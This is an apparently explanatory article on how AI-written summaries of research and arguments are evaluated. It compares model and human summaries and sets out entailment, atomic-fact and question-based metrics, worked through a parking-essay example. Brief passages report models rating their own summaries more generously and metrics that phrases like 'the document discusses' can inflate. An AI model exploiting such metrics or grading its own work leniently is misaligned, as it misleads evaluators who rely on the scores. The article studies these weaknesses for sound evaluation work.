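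ChatGPT summarized each paper in response to three prompts, from a general request to the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then scored the summaries from one to five on how compelling they were and whether they could go into the press package. The average scores were all between two and three. Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl that ChatGPT could "transcribe" a study by restating it in simpler words, but could not "translate" it by explaining how it fits with other research. ChatGPT also called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team changed the prompt to forbid the word.

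The most serious error that Eisenstadt described to The Last Word on Nothing was presenting a correlation as a cause. A study had found a correlation between a higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia. One of ChatGPT's titles was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." Similar mistakes occurred a few times. Eisenstadt said an editor would have to read the paper, including its methods section, to notice. ChatGPT did better on review articles, perhaps because their authors had already interpreted the research.

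The scores are weak evidence. The raters knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, compared them with their own work and had a professional interest in the outcome. They also scored style and usefulness more than accuracy. Eisenstadt defended the lack of blinding by arguing that only someone who knows a paper will notice that a summary omits the sample size or doesn't say that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to use informed raters, but they could still rate unlabeled summaries, preferably of papers that a colleague had covered. The test also ended before the team could try reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The test is more useful as a record of the kinds of error to expect than as a measure of how common they are now.

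### Evidence from newer models

Grawitch gave Peters and Chin-Yee's own article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the three prompts from their study. The same overgeneralizations did not reliably appear in the summaries, though Grawitch says a trial on one article is only anecdotal.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested later models on a related task. The models answered 40 research questions that nobody had yet studied, drawn from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. The answers made the questions sound partly settled and overstated what related papers had established. All six leading systems showed this kind of gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better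 judgments but had larger gaps.

The models also recognized most of their overstatements when they checked the papers' full texts in a separate step. Zyskind built answers from the separate judgments and checks, which raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of plain statements from 8 to 95 percent. Answering a question about the literature is different from summarizing one paper, so these figures don't estimate how often current models widen a finding. But they suggest that models overstate more because of how they write than because they can't recognize an overstatement. If so, checking each claim after the summary is finished should work better than asking for accuracy beforehand.

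*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of recent models with human summarizers. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets: Chinese novels, research papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three people ranked one human summary and five machine summaries without knowing which was which. The human summary ranked above each model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons.

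On five-point scales, raters scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated GPT's and Claude's summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may therefore prefer the less accurate one. Liu and colleagues also had people write 120 new summaries without AI, and the human lead in content grew on every dataset, so it is unlikely that the original human summaries scored higher on content because they were unusually good.

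The same five models then judged the summaries. When no model could judge its own work, human summaries won 70 to 95 percent of comparisons. The judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 71.5 to 84.2 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being rated. When the models could also judge their own summaries, the average human lead in faithfulness fell from 0.43 to 0.29 points, so a company should not rely on a model to grade its own summaries.

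The gap between human and machine summaries was larger for longer research papers. Human summaries scored 0.18 points higher on informativeness in the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points higher in the longest third.

Liu and colleagues also split the summaries into single claims and checked each one automatically against the source and the web. Using both as evidence, human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries on all five datasets. When only the source counted, human summaries still scored higher on four datasets, but on the research papers they scored below all five models (0.689 against a model average of 0.741). Liu and colleagues explain that people who write for the public add true background that is not in the paper, which a source-only check counts as unsupported.

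Checking a summary against web evidence can hide a change to the paper's claim. Suppose a trial shows that a drug works in children, and the summary states that the drug works. If other trials have found that it works in adults, the web evidence will support the summary's sentence, even though the paper claimed only that the drug works in children. An evaluator can avoid this problem by checking what the summary attributes to the paper against the paper alone, and using outside evidence only for background.

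### Five abstracts of the same paper

The raters scored four qualities, but not whether a reader could tell what the source argued. But Liu and colleagues published a case study that lets anyone check this. They gave the five models the text of their own paper, which was not yet public, and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words covering the paper's motivation, methods, findings and conclusions. They listed eight errors in the abstracts.

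All eight errors concern details. GPT named the wrong model as closest to human performance and the wrong bias as one the study controlled for. Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and counted eight measures of language instead of seven. Gemini got the name of a fact-checking method wrong. Qwen attached a range of scores to one method without support, and Kimi singled out two models as nearly identical in style when the paper did not.

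The remaining item on the error list is doubtful. Gemini wrote that self-judging mainly raises models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness, and the list gives coherence and conciseness as the correct answer. But in the paper's results, including self-judgments changed the average faithfulness score the most, by 0.14 points, and the informativeness score the least, by 0.06. Gemini was therefore right about faithfulness but wrong about informativeness, and the correction is also only half right.

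The list does not score the paper's central claim, which is easy to identify because Liu and colleagues call it their "central thesis". They argue that summarization is not a solved problem, since current models have raised the minimum standard but have not matched the best human work. The table compares each abstract with that claim.

| Model | Listed errors | Treatment of the central claim |
|---|---|---|
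| GPT-5.4 | 2 | Stated: the paper "challenges the prevailing narrative" that models have largely solved summarization |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | Stated: summarization "remains an open research problem" despite strong recent models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | Missing: the abstract gives the methods and results only |
| Qwen3.5 | 1 | Stated: models raise the floor, but the ceiling "remains out of reach" |
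| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | Stated: the paper offers "evidence against the claim" that models have solved summarization |

Gemini's abstract has two listed errors, as do GPT's and Claude's. Correcting both would leave it with no listed errors, but it would still lack the thesis. It does report that human summaries scored higher on content, so a reader might guess the rest and is unlikely to believe the opposite. This is a milder failure than the parking summary that seemed to favor abolition.

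One paper can't show how often this happens, and this one was an easy test because its thesis is in the title and the prompt asked for the conclusions.

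## Scoring summaries with entailment metrics

Most automatic accuracy checks would not penalize Gemini's abstract for leaving out the thesis. Many of these checks are entailment metrics, which use a model to judge whether one text supports another. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this property "grounded factuality", meaning whether the given context logically supports a statement. An entailment metric can detect a missing thesis only if the evaluator tests whether the summary supports the thesis, instead of whether the source supports the summary.

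### How SummaC works

Natural language inference (NLI) models take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and output the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of these models were trained on pairs of single sentences and do badly on whole documents. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a four-sentence document does not support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary, but an NLI model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

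SummaC compares sentences instead, in four steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the source sentence as premise and the summary sentence as hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest probability, which represents its best support anywhere in the source.
4. Average these highest values.

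The example produces these numbers:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The third sentence is at fault, with a score of 0.04. Without it, the summary would score 0.985.

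Keeping only the highest value makes the score depend on a single prediction, which may be wrong. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version, SummaC-Conv, which uses all the values in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 bands and is trained on 10,000 artificial examples to turn the counts into one number. They tested both versions on six collections of news summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent and the simple version 72.1 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent summaries that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent.

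Comparing single sentences loses context. The thesis sentence of the parking essay says that the city "should not abolish them" without explaining what "them" means. An NLI model given only this sentence may assign a low entailment score to the first sentence of Summary B, even though it is accurate. Similarly, when a summary sentence merges two source sentences, neither one entails it alone. Laban and colleagues found that blocks of two source sentences worked about as well as single ones, so an evaluator of essays can use larger blocks with little loss of accuracy.

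### Atomic facts and fact-checking models

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40 percent of the sentences in biographies ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the text

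On this measure, parking Summary A still beats Summary B, by 1 to 0.8.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the method's three assumptions: that whether the source supports a fact is beyond reasonable dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Arguments fit them badly because readers disagree about what an editorial implies, a thesis matters more than an incidental detail, and speakers in a debate contradict each other.

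Splitting can also separate a claim from its qualifier. Suppose a model divides Summary B's first sentence into "the city should not abolish parking minimums" and "buses should run every ten minutes". The first piece is now the same overstatement as in Summary C, so Summary B loses a point even though it is accurate. An evaluator who splits arguments into atomic facts should keep each claim and its conditions in one unit.

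Developers trained more recent checkers specifically for this task. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a 770-million-parameter model trained on realistic errors written by GPT-4. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that now contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average balanced accuracy on the benchmark was 79.45 percent as of November 15, 2026. Their company's system, which combines the answers of three models, scored 79.51 percent, effectively a tie.

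The part of the benchmark most relevant to essay summaries pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. The six published systems with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9 to 67.8 percent on this part, and GauntletScore scored 76.45 percent. Averages can also hide how often a checker accepts unsupported claims. Two of the models in GauntletScore, used alone, accepted about 89 percent of supported claims across the benchmark but caught only about 67 percent of unsupported ones.

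Some checkers now explain their verdicts. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained models to quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error and write a correction. Two of their error types can distort an argument: restating a forecast as something that happened, and reversing a link between two events, such as which one caused the other. The two trained models correctly labeled 87 and 89 percent of the reversed links, while general models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly labeled 0 to 27 percent. The test errors came from the same procedure as the training errors, so the advantage may be smaller on real summaries. The general models may also have noticed some errors but mislabeled them. Evaluators should include reversed links when they test a checker, because these errors can turn an author's reason into a conclusion.

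### Why a missing thesis does not lower the score

All these metrics normally treat the source as the premise and each piece of the summary as a hypothesis, so they don't check whether the summary omits the thesis. In SummaC's table, the row for source sentence 4 contains nothing above 0.01, which means the sentence has almost no connection to the summary. Even if that sentence were the author's thesis, the summary would still score 0.67, because SummaC uses only the highest value in each column.

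Min and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in FActScore, where a text with fewer facts may score higher. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be in *SAUCE*, where GPT-4o summarized telephone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, first from accurate English translations and then from automatic transcripts and translations full of errors. With the faulty versions, the summaries' coverage of important facts fell by nearly half, but their faithfulness stayed above 90 percent because GPT-4o had responded to the poor input by writing more vaguely.

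The same limit explains a result in the study of extractive summaries by Zhang and colleagues. They compared existing metrics with their annotators' labels for summaries that mislead only through what they select. Two entailment metrics, FactCC and DAE, had correlations of zero and 0.06. BERTScore, which measures textual similarity, had the highest correlation of the five existing metrics, at 0.11. Their new metric, ExtEval, correlated at 0.54 with the total number of problems in a summary but at only 0.04 with the labels for misleading selection.

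The label was rare and annotators often disagreed about it, so even a good metric was unlikely to correlate strongly with it. The metrics are also old, but a newer, more accurate one would not solve the problem, because it would correctly score these summaries as entailed by the source.

### Reversing the test

To detect a missing thesis, an evaluator can make the summary the premise and the reference claim the hypothesis. Researchers already use this direction to measure coverage. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, splits a reference summary into single statements and calculates "claim recall":

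claim recall = reference statements that the summary entails ÷ all reference statements

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) tests each fact in the reference against the generated hospital summary, and each fact in the generated summary against the reference. In SAUCE, a language model produces the statements by listing the 20 most important facts in the conversation. As with any coverage score, the thesis may then count for only a small part of the result, here one twentieth. A test of whether a summary keeps the thesis should use a list containing only the reference claim.

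For the parking essay, the reference claim is "The city should not abolish parking minimums until buses run every ten minutes." Summary A fails because nothing in it entails this claim, but Summary B states it and passes.

Summary C also passes, at least on a strict reading, although it omits the condition. If the city should not abolish parking minimums at all, then it should not abolish them before the buses improve. The reversed test has this weakness in general, because dropping a qualifier usually makes a claim stronger, and a stronger claim entails the weaker one. For example, "prices will rise" entails "prices will probably rise", so a summary that removes the author's "probably" can pass.

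One solution is to split the reference claim so that the condition becomes a statement of its own:

- Part 1: The city should not abolish parking minimums while buses run less often than every ten minutes.
- Part 2: The author's objection ends once buses run every ten minutes.

The results below are a careful reader's judgments, not a model's output. The reader takes "not until" in its everyday sense, which implies the objection ends when the condition is met.

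| Summary | Essay supports the summary's sentences | Summary entails part 1 | Summary entails part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | No | No |
| B | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | Yes | No |

Unlike the usual direction, the reversed test puts the summaries in the right order and identifies what each one lost.

Another solution is to test entailment in both directions for the sentence that carries the claim. The evaluator finds the summary sentence that best supports the reference claim, then checks whether the source entails that sentence. Summary B's first sentence passes, but Summary C's fails because the essay never opposes abolition unconditionally. The evaluator should report this result separately from the average for the other sentences.

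### What the reversed test still misses

The reversed test shows that a claim is somewhere in the summary, but not that readers would see it as the main one. Suppose a summary has five sentences on rents and construction costs and mentions the bus condition only in a subordinate clause of the fourth. The summary entails both parts of the reference claim, but many readers would think the essay was about the cost of housing. Someone has to identify the summary's main point before comparing it with the reference claim.

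A summary can also attribute the claim to the wrong speaker: "The bus drivers' union says the city should not abolish parking minimums until buses run every ten minutes." This sentence does not entail the reference claim, because what a union says may be false, but a model may still accept it. Sung and colleagues tested an NLI model on statements about telephone conversations and let it search each whole conversation for support. At the threshold they later used, it accepted 92.2 percent of the supported statements but rejected only 39.7 percent of the unsupported ones. Most of the mistakes they examined involved the wrong speaker or the wrong tense. In one case, a speaker said that "he" was on the television show *Murphy Brown*, and the model accepted a statement that the speaker was on it. Some labels in the dataset are questionable, so the exact rates are uncertain, but errors about who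 said what are a serious concern for summaries of debates.

A very strict model has the opposite problem and could fail a summary for attributing the claim correctly, because "The author argues that the city should not abolish parking minimums" does not entail "the city should not abolish parking minimums". An evaluator can avoid this by starting the reference claim with "The author argues that" and instructing the model to treat unattributed statements in the summary as the author's. A summary that attributes the claim to the author then passes, and one that attributes it to the union fails.

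People can tell whether a text asserts a claim or only quotes it reliably enough to be useful. Min and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman in which the search tool Perplexity repeated a *Guardian* writer's praise without attribution. Wikipedia included the words only as a quotation, and the human annotators marked the statement as unsupported.

### Stress tests of the metrics

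Both directions depend on models that respond to meaning rather than incidental wording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics, including SummaC-Conv and MiniCheck. They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". When they replaced the real summaries with this fragment, it scored more than 0.2 points higher on average than they did on four of the metrics.

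Adding such phrases to the end of real summaries raised their scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting factual errors did. With SummaC-Conv, correcting errors did not raise scores. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose because it was striking, a claim that water has "structural memory" had a MiniCheck score of 0.005, which rose to 0.49 when "The document discusses" was added.

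Few people would add these words just to raise a score, but summarizers sometimes use similar ones, as in the browser summary that softened "argues" to "discusses whether". Ramprasad and Wallace did not test such changes, but their results suggest that a metric could give a higher score to a summary that reduces an author's claim to a topic. Training a model to raise that score could make these summaries more common.

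Averaging creates another way to raise a score. Adding a sentence copied from the source to the SummaC example would raise its score from 0.67 to about 0.75 without fixing the unsupported sentence. When Ramprasad and Wallace added random source sentences to inaccurate summaries, most of the metrics gave those summaries higher scores. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the lowest sentence score along with the average.

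The sixth metric, a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a score, was much more robust, but its scores depended partly on the model's prior knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the source was accurate. The rate is low, but it is a reason to test LLM judges on texts that argue against accepted opinion.

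Long texts are also difficult for these metrics to score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. Since most of the metrics can't process a whole long document, they retrieved the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, kept the sentence's best score against those passages and averaged the scores across sentences. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing them, simplifying them or using an equivalent negative.

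None of the metrics gave fully stable scores. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but it had difficulty with equivalent negatives, especially in the legal texts. UniEval, which is built on yes-or-no questions, failed on equivalent negatives in all three collections. This matters for arguments because a thesis is often negative. A summarizer could reasonably turn "the city should not abolish parking minimums" into "the city should keep parking minimums", and the score should stay the same. Mujahid and colleagues checked GPT-4o's rewrites with an entailment model, but some may still have changed the meaning.

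They also found that the metrics became less reliable on claims that resemble many parts of the source. A thesis is likely to be such a claim because the rest of the text discusses it from several angles. The evidence for "the essay opposes abolition for now" may be spread over a dozen paragraphs, while a figure such as 70 percent usually appears in one place. A metric's average accuracy may therefore overstate how well it checks the thesis.

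The order of the source material can also affect a metric's accuracy. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on eight collections of long documents or groups of documents with human labels. A metric based on GPT-4o reached 64.1 percent balanced accuracy when it read everything at once. Rearranging the documents changed its accuracy by as much as 7.8 points on a collection of news articles, even though their original order was random. That collection had only 90 summaries, so part of the change may be chance, but order made some difference in all five collections tested this way.

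They recommend scoring each document separately and keeping the highest score, which was almost as accurate (63.3 percent) and does not depend on the order of the documents. This is sensible for news articles that report the same events, but risky for a debate. If one speaker says that a tax would close small shops and another denies it, the highest score will show full support for the unqualified statement that the tax would close them. For debates, the evaluator should attribute each statement to a speaker and check it only against what that speaker said.

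### Changing the source to find an omission

Entailment metrics compare the words of two texts. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead tests for omissions using the probability a language model assigns to a summary. It replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and leaves the summary unchanged. The summary's probability should fall if it states the original fact, because it no longer fits the source, and should change little if it omits the fact.

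In the parking essay, an evaluator could change "until buses run every ten minutes" to "until buses run every five minutes". Summary B should then become less probable because it mentions ten minutes. Summary C gives no condition, so its probability should stay about the same.

The measurement uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of the summary (a word or part of a word), given the source and the tokens before it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the summary's score, and the effect of the change is a difference between two scores:

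effect = score with the original source − score with the changed source

A small effect suggests that the summary omits the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues repeat the measurement with up to three different replacements and average the effects, because any one replacement may be a poor choice.

They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one included a chosen fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer, for example by changing "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "a large share of primary schools". Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters supplied the probabilities. The results below are AUROC values, which give the chance that the method scores a summary without the fact as more likely to have an omission than a summary with it, where guessing gives 0.5.

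| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Several replacements, averaged | 0.764–0.825 |
| One replacement | 0.713–0.779 |
| Deleting the fact from the source | 0.731–0.787 |
| Using a replacement from a different example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| One replacement, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |
| Best entailment baseline | 0.640 |

The method scored near chance on mismatched replacements and unrelated deletions, which shows that it responds to the chosen fact rather than to just any change in the source. With one replacement, it scored highest on quantities (0.888) and lower on qualifications (0.766) and reasons for decisions (0.719), although each group had only 20 to 24 pairs.

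The score's main weakness is that part of its signal comes from words that the summary shares with the source. When Karkehabadi and colleagues reworded the facts in the source without changing their meaning, the summaries' probabilities changed too. After they subtracted that effect (the paraphrase adjustment), the AUROC fell to about 0.6. In one pair, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source gave the right answer, but changing it to "straightforward", which should have had no effect, reversed the order of the two summaries. Karkehabadi and colleagues say that the score complements other evidence and is not a probability that the summary covers the fact. They found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing those pairs hardly changed the main results.

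The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the reversed test. The entailment baselines check the summary itself for the missing fact, and the best of them did only moderately better than guessing. The omissions were subtle, and the NLI model was much weaker than the best current fact-checkers, so the result does not show how often a reversed test would fail to detect that a thesis is missing altogether. The pairs tested something closer to a lost qualifier. After the adjustment for paraphrase, COVERAGE-TRACE did no better than the best entailment baseline.

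COVERAGE-TRACE needs a model whose token probabilities are available, but a different model can have written the summary, so an evaluator can use an open model to check a closed model's summary. The evaluator must still choose which fact to change, and for an argument the obvious candidates are the reference claim and its conditions. The reversed entailment test is simpler and should come first, with COVERAGE-TRACE as a second check on the qualifiers. If the two tests give different results for a condition, a person should read the summary.

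## Scoring summaries by asking questions

Instead of judging entailment, a question-based metric compares answers, in three steps:

1. Write questions about a text.
2. Answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the source or from a reference summary written by a person.
3. Compare the two sets of answers.

The text that the questions come from determines what the score measures. Questions drawn from the summary test faithfulness. For example, the answer to "What share of residents drive to work?" is 80 percent in parking Summary B but 70 percent in the essay, so Summary B loses a point. Questions drawn from the source test coverage. For example, a reader of Summary A can't answer "How often do buses run now?", a question drawn from the essay. Only questions from the source or a reference can reveal a missing thesis, because questions drawn from a summary won't cover a thesis it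 omits.

### QuestEval and QAEval

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines both directions in one score, using questions drawn from the source and questions drawn from the summary. It treats every name and noun in a text as a possible answer, and a trained model writes a question to fit each one. A second model then tries to answer each question from the other text, and can report that the text contains no answer.

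- faithfulness = average word overlap between the two texts' answers to questions from the summary
- coverage = total weight of the source questions that the summary answers ÷ total weight of all source questions
- QuestEval score = 2 × faithfulness × coverage ÷ (faithfulness + coverage)

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. The weights come from a third model trained on news articles and their human-written summaries. In training, a question counted as important if the human summary answered it.

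Scialom and colleagues tested QuestEval on 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Its scores, which require no reference summaries, had an average correlation of 0.335 with expert ratings of four qualities. BERTScore, the best of the older metrics, reached 0.231 with eleven reference summaries per article and 0.118 with one. QuestEval's learned weights helped only slightly, raising the correlation with ratings of relevance from 0.375 to 0.392.

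The coverage formula gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that a correct answer in different words would still count. But a summary that reversed the author's stance would also count as covering it, and only the faithfulness part of the score could reflect the error.

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) introduced QAEval, which draws its questions from reference summaries. Its score is the share of these questions that a model answers correctly using the summary being tested. The expected answers are noun phrases, such as "several churches".

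QAEval was much better at ranking systems than at judging individual summaries. On a benchmark with 48 document sets, the systems' average scores correlated with expert ratings at up to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a method in which experts match the content by hand. For individual summaries, the correlation was at most 0.46, compared with 0.59 for the manual method. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that errors average out over the more than 5,000 questions behind each system's score, but not over the roughly 110 behind a single summary's. A company could therefore use QAEval to help choose a summarizer, but an editor couldn't rely on it to check whether a particular summary lost the thesis.

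Many of the errors came from comparing answers. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model found "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both phrases refer to the same event, but a word-matching test gives the model's answer almost no credit. On this benchmark, a person accepted 84 percent of the answers the model gave to answerable questions, but an exact-match test accepted only 31 percent. Word matching would probably do even worse on a thesis, which a summarizer can phrase in many more ways than a name.

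### What has replaced them

Newer methods use a large language model to write and answer the questions. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to write 6 to 12 questions about the source, including "why" and "how" questions, and rank them by importance. The model then answers them from the summary or replies "UNANSWERABLE". Coverage is the share of questions it answers, so a wrong answer still counts, as in QuestEval.

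The older metrics did badly on long documents. For government reports averaging more than 27,000 words, QuestEval's coverage scores had a rank correlation of −0.36 with human ratings, and QAEval's had a correlation of zero. LongSumEval reached 0.52 with the larger of two models and 0.24 with the smaller. These figures come from only 12 systems and 17 reports, so the exact values are uncertain.

Three people also checked the questions and judged that 92 percent asked for key information, but that only 60 percent of the question sets covered every key aspect of the document. They did not record whether the thesis was among the missing aspects. The test documents were news articles, research papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents, with no collection of opinion writing.

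Questions that a summary leaves unanswered can also guide its revision. When Nguyen and colleagues gave them to a model as a list of points to add, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.77 for patents. Coverage also rose in both collections of research papers, but the score for factual consistency rose from 0.76 to 0.80 in one and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 in the other. The questions came from the same metric that measured the improvement, which probably inflates the result. Still, an evaluator could use this method to restore a missing thesis by including a question about it.

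Another recent approach uses the same questions for every summary. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* includes a question about whether the summary reflects the relative importance of the source's key points. This question could catch a side point presented as the main one, but the judge has to identify the main point on its own.

### Why automatic questions miss the thesis

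Nouns make convenient answers because software can easily find and compare them, but the most important words in a thesis are often not nouns. In "the city should not abolish them until buses run every ten minutes", the nouns are "city", "buses" and "minutes". A generator that works from nouns might produce the question "Who should not abolish parking minimums until buses run every ten minutes?" with the expected answer "the city". That question contains the whole thesis but tests only who should act. Because the generator picks only nouns as answers, it can never test "should not" or "until".

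A summary with the opposite message could get credit for this question. Summary A begins with "The city council wants to abolish parking minimums", so a model that matches words might answer "the city council", which overlaps with "the city". Deutsch and colleagues found that their model's questions often copied most of the original sentence, and they suspect that the extra words helped the answering model find matches.

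Writing a question for every noun phrase also gives sentences with many noun phrases more weight in the score. The parking essay's first sentence, which is background, has twice as many as the thesis.

Evaluators can instead prompt a model to write questions about the argument. In *A Question-Answering Approach to Evaluating Legal Summaries*, Xu and Ashley (2023) had GPT-4 write questions about the issue, reasons and conclusion in reference summaries of Canadian court cases. GPT-4 then used machine summaries to answer the questions and graded its own answers. The table shows how closely its grades matched a human evaluator's for summaries by three systems.

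| Question about | Correlation between GPT-4's grades and the human's |
|---|---|
| Issue | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| Conclusion | 0.12 to 0.57 |
| Reasons | −0.09 to 0.43 |

Xu and Ashley conclude that the method tends to agree with people on issues and reasons, but in their own figures it did worst on reasons for two of the three systems. None of these correlations is precise, because the study used only 48 questions about ten cases. The study does show that a model can write usable questions about an argument, though grading the answers was harder. The human evaluator found that 42 of the 48 questions captured the required information.

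### Weighting the parking questions

The next table lists eight factual questions about the parking essay and two about its central claim. "Yes" means a careful reader could answer correctly from the summary alone.

| Question | Correct answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants to abolish parking minimums? | The city council | Yes | No | No |
| What must developers build with every new home? | A set number of parking spaces | Yes | No | No |
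| Who has to build the parking spaces? | Developers | Yes | No | No |
| Which new homes need parking spaces? | All of them | Yes | No | No |
| What do the minimums raise? | Rents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much do they add to the cost of an apartment? | About $30,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How do most residents get to work? | They drive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What share of residents drive to work? | 70 percent | Yes | No | Yes |
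| What does the author want the city to do about the minimums for now? | Keep them | No | Yes | Yes |
| What would have to change before the author accepted abolition? | Buses would have to run every ten minutes | No | Yes | No |

If every question counts equally, Summary A scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80, and Summaries B and C each score 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50. The summary that misleads readers about the author's position wins easily. An evaluator can change this by giving the two claim questions a fixed share of the total, called the claim weight here:

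score = claim weight × share of claim questions correct + (1 − claim weight) × share of factual questions correct

With a claim weight of one half, the scores are:

- Summary A: 0.5 × 0/2 + 0.5 × 8/8 = 0.50
- Summary B: 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.69
- Summary C: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.50

Summary B now ranks first, as it should. But Summary A still ties with Summary C, even though Summary C's readers know which side the author is on. The clearest solution is to report the scores on the claim questions separately: zero of two for A, two of two for B and one of two for C. An evaluator who needs a single number can also report the weighted score.

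The choice of factual questions also affects the result. Four of the eight come from the essay's first sentence, and none covers how often buses run now, which Summary B states and Summary A omits. Adding that question to the equally weighted list would narrow the gap to 0.73 against 0.55. Even with equal weights, whoever writes the list decides how much each part of the essay affects the score.

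### Who should set the weights

The right weights depend on what readers need from the summary. Scialom and colleagues give the example of a contract, where the buyer and the seller may care about different clauses. Their own weights reflect what the people who summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles chose to include. Those weights are reasonable for news, but for an editorial they could favor the facts a news editor would keep over the opinion.

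Experts don't always agree on what matters. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had three medical annotators choose four of ten questions about each health research abstract, concentrating on the study's motivation and results. On the ten abstracts that all three annotated, their selections overlapped by 41 percent, measured as shared questions divided by all questions chosen. At that rate, two people who each pick four questions would typically have two or three in common. The annotators settled their differences by discussion, though Chan and colleagues point out that several selections can be equally valid.

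An evaluator can defend a claim weight by explaining what the summaries are for and fixing the weight before seeing any of them. If readers will use the summaries to decide whether they agree with an author, giving the claim at least half the weight is easy to justify. If they only need to look up figures, a lower weight may be fine. The developer of the summarizer should not set the weight, because the choice can decide which system scores highest.

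The evaluator should also report how much the ranking depends on the claim weight. In the parking example, Summary B beats Summary A at any weight above about 0.38. Readers who prefer a different weight can then see that 0.4 and 0.7 give the same order, but 0.3 reverses it.

### Tests with human readers

People can answer the questions too. If they see only the summary, their answers show directly what it leads readers to believe.

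Asking readers to rate a summary is not enough to establish how well they understood it. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people without medical training plain-language summaries of biomedical abstracts, some written by humans and others by GPT-4. Readers rated both kinds similarly on most qualities, but answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human versions. Guo and colleagues also tested whether ten automatic metrics predicted these answers. Only QAEval had a statistically significant relationship with them, although two measures of coherence narrowly missed the threshold.

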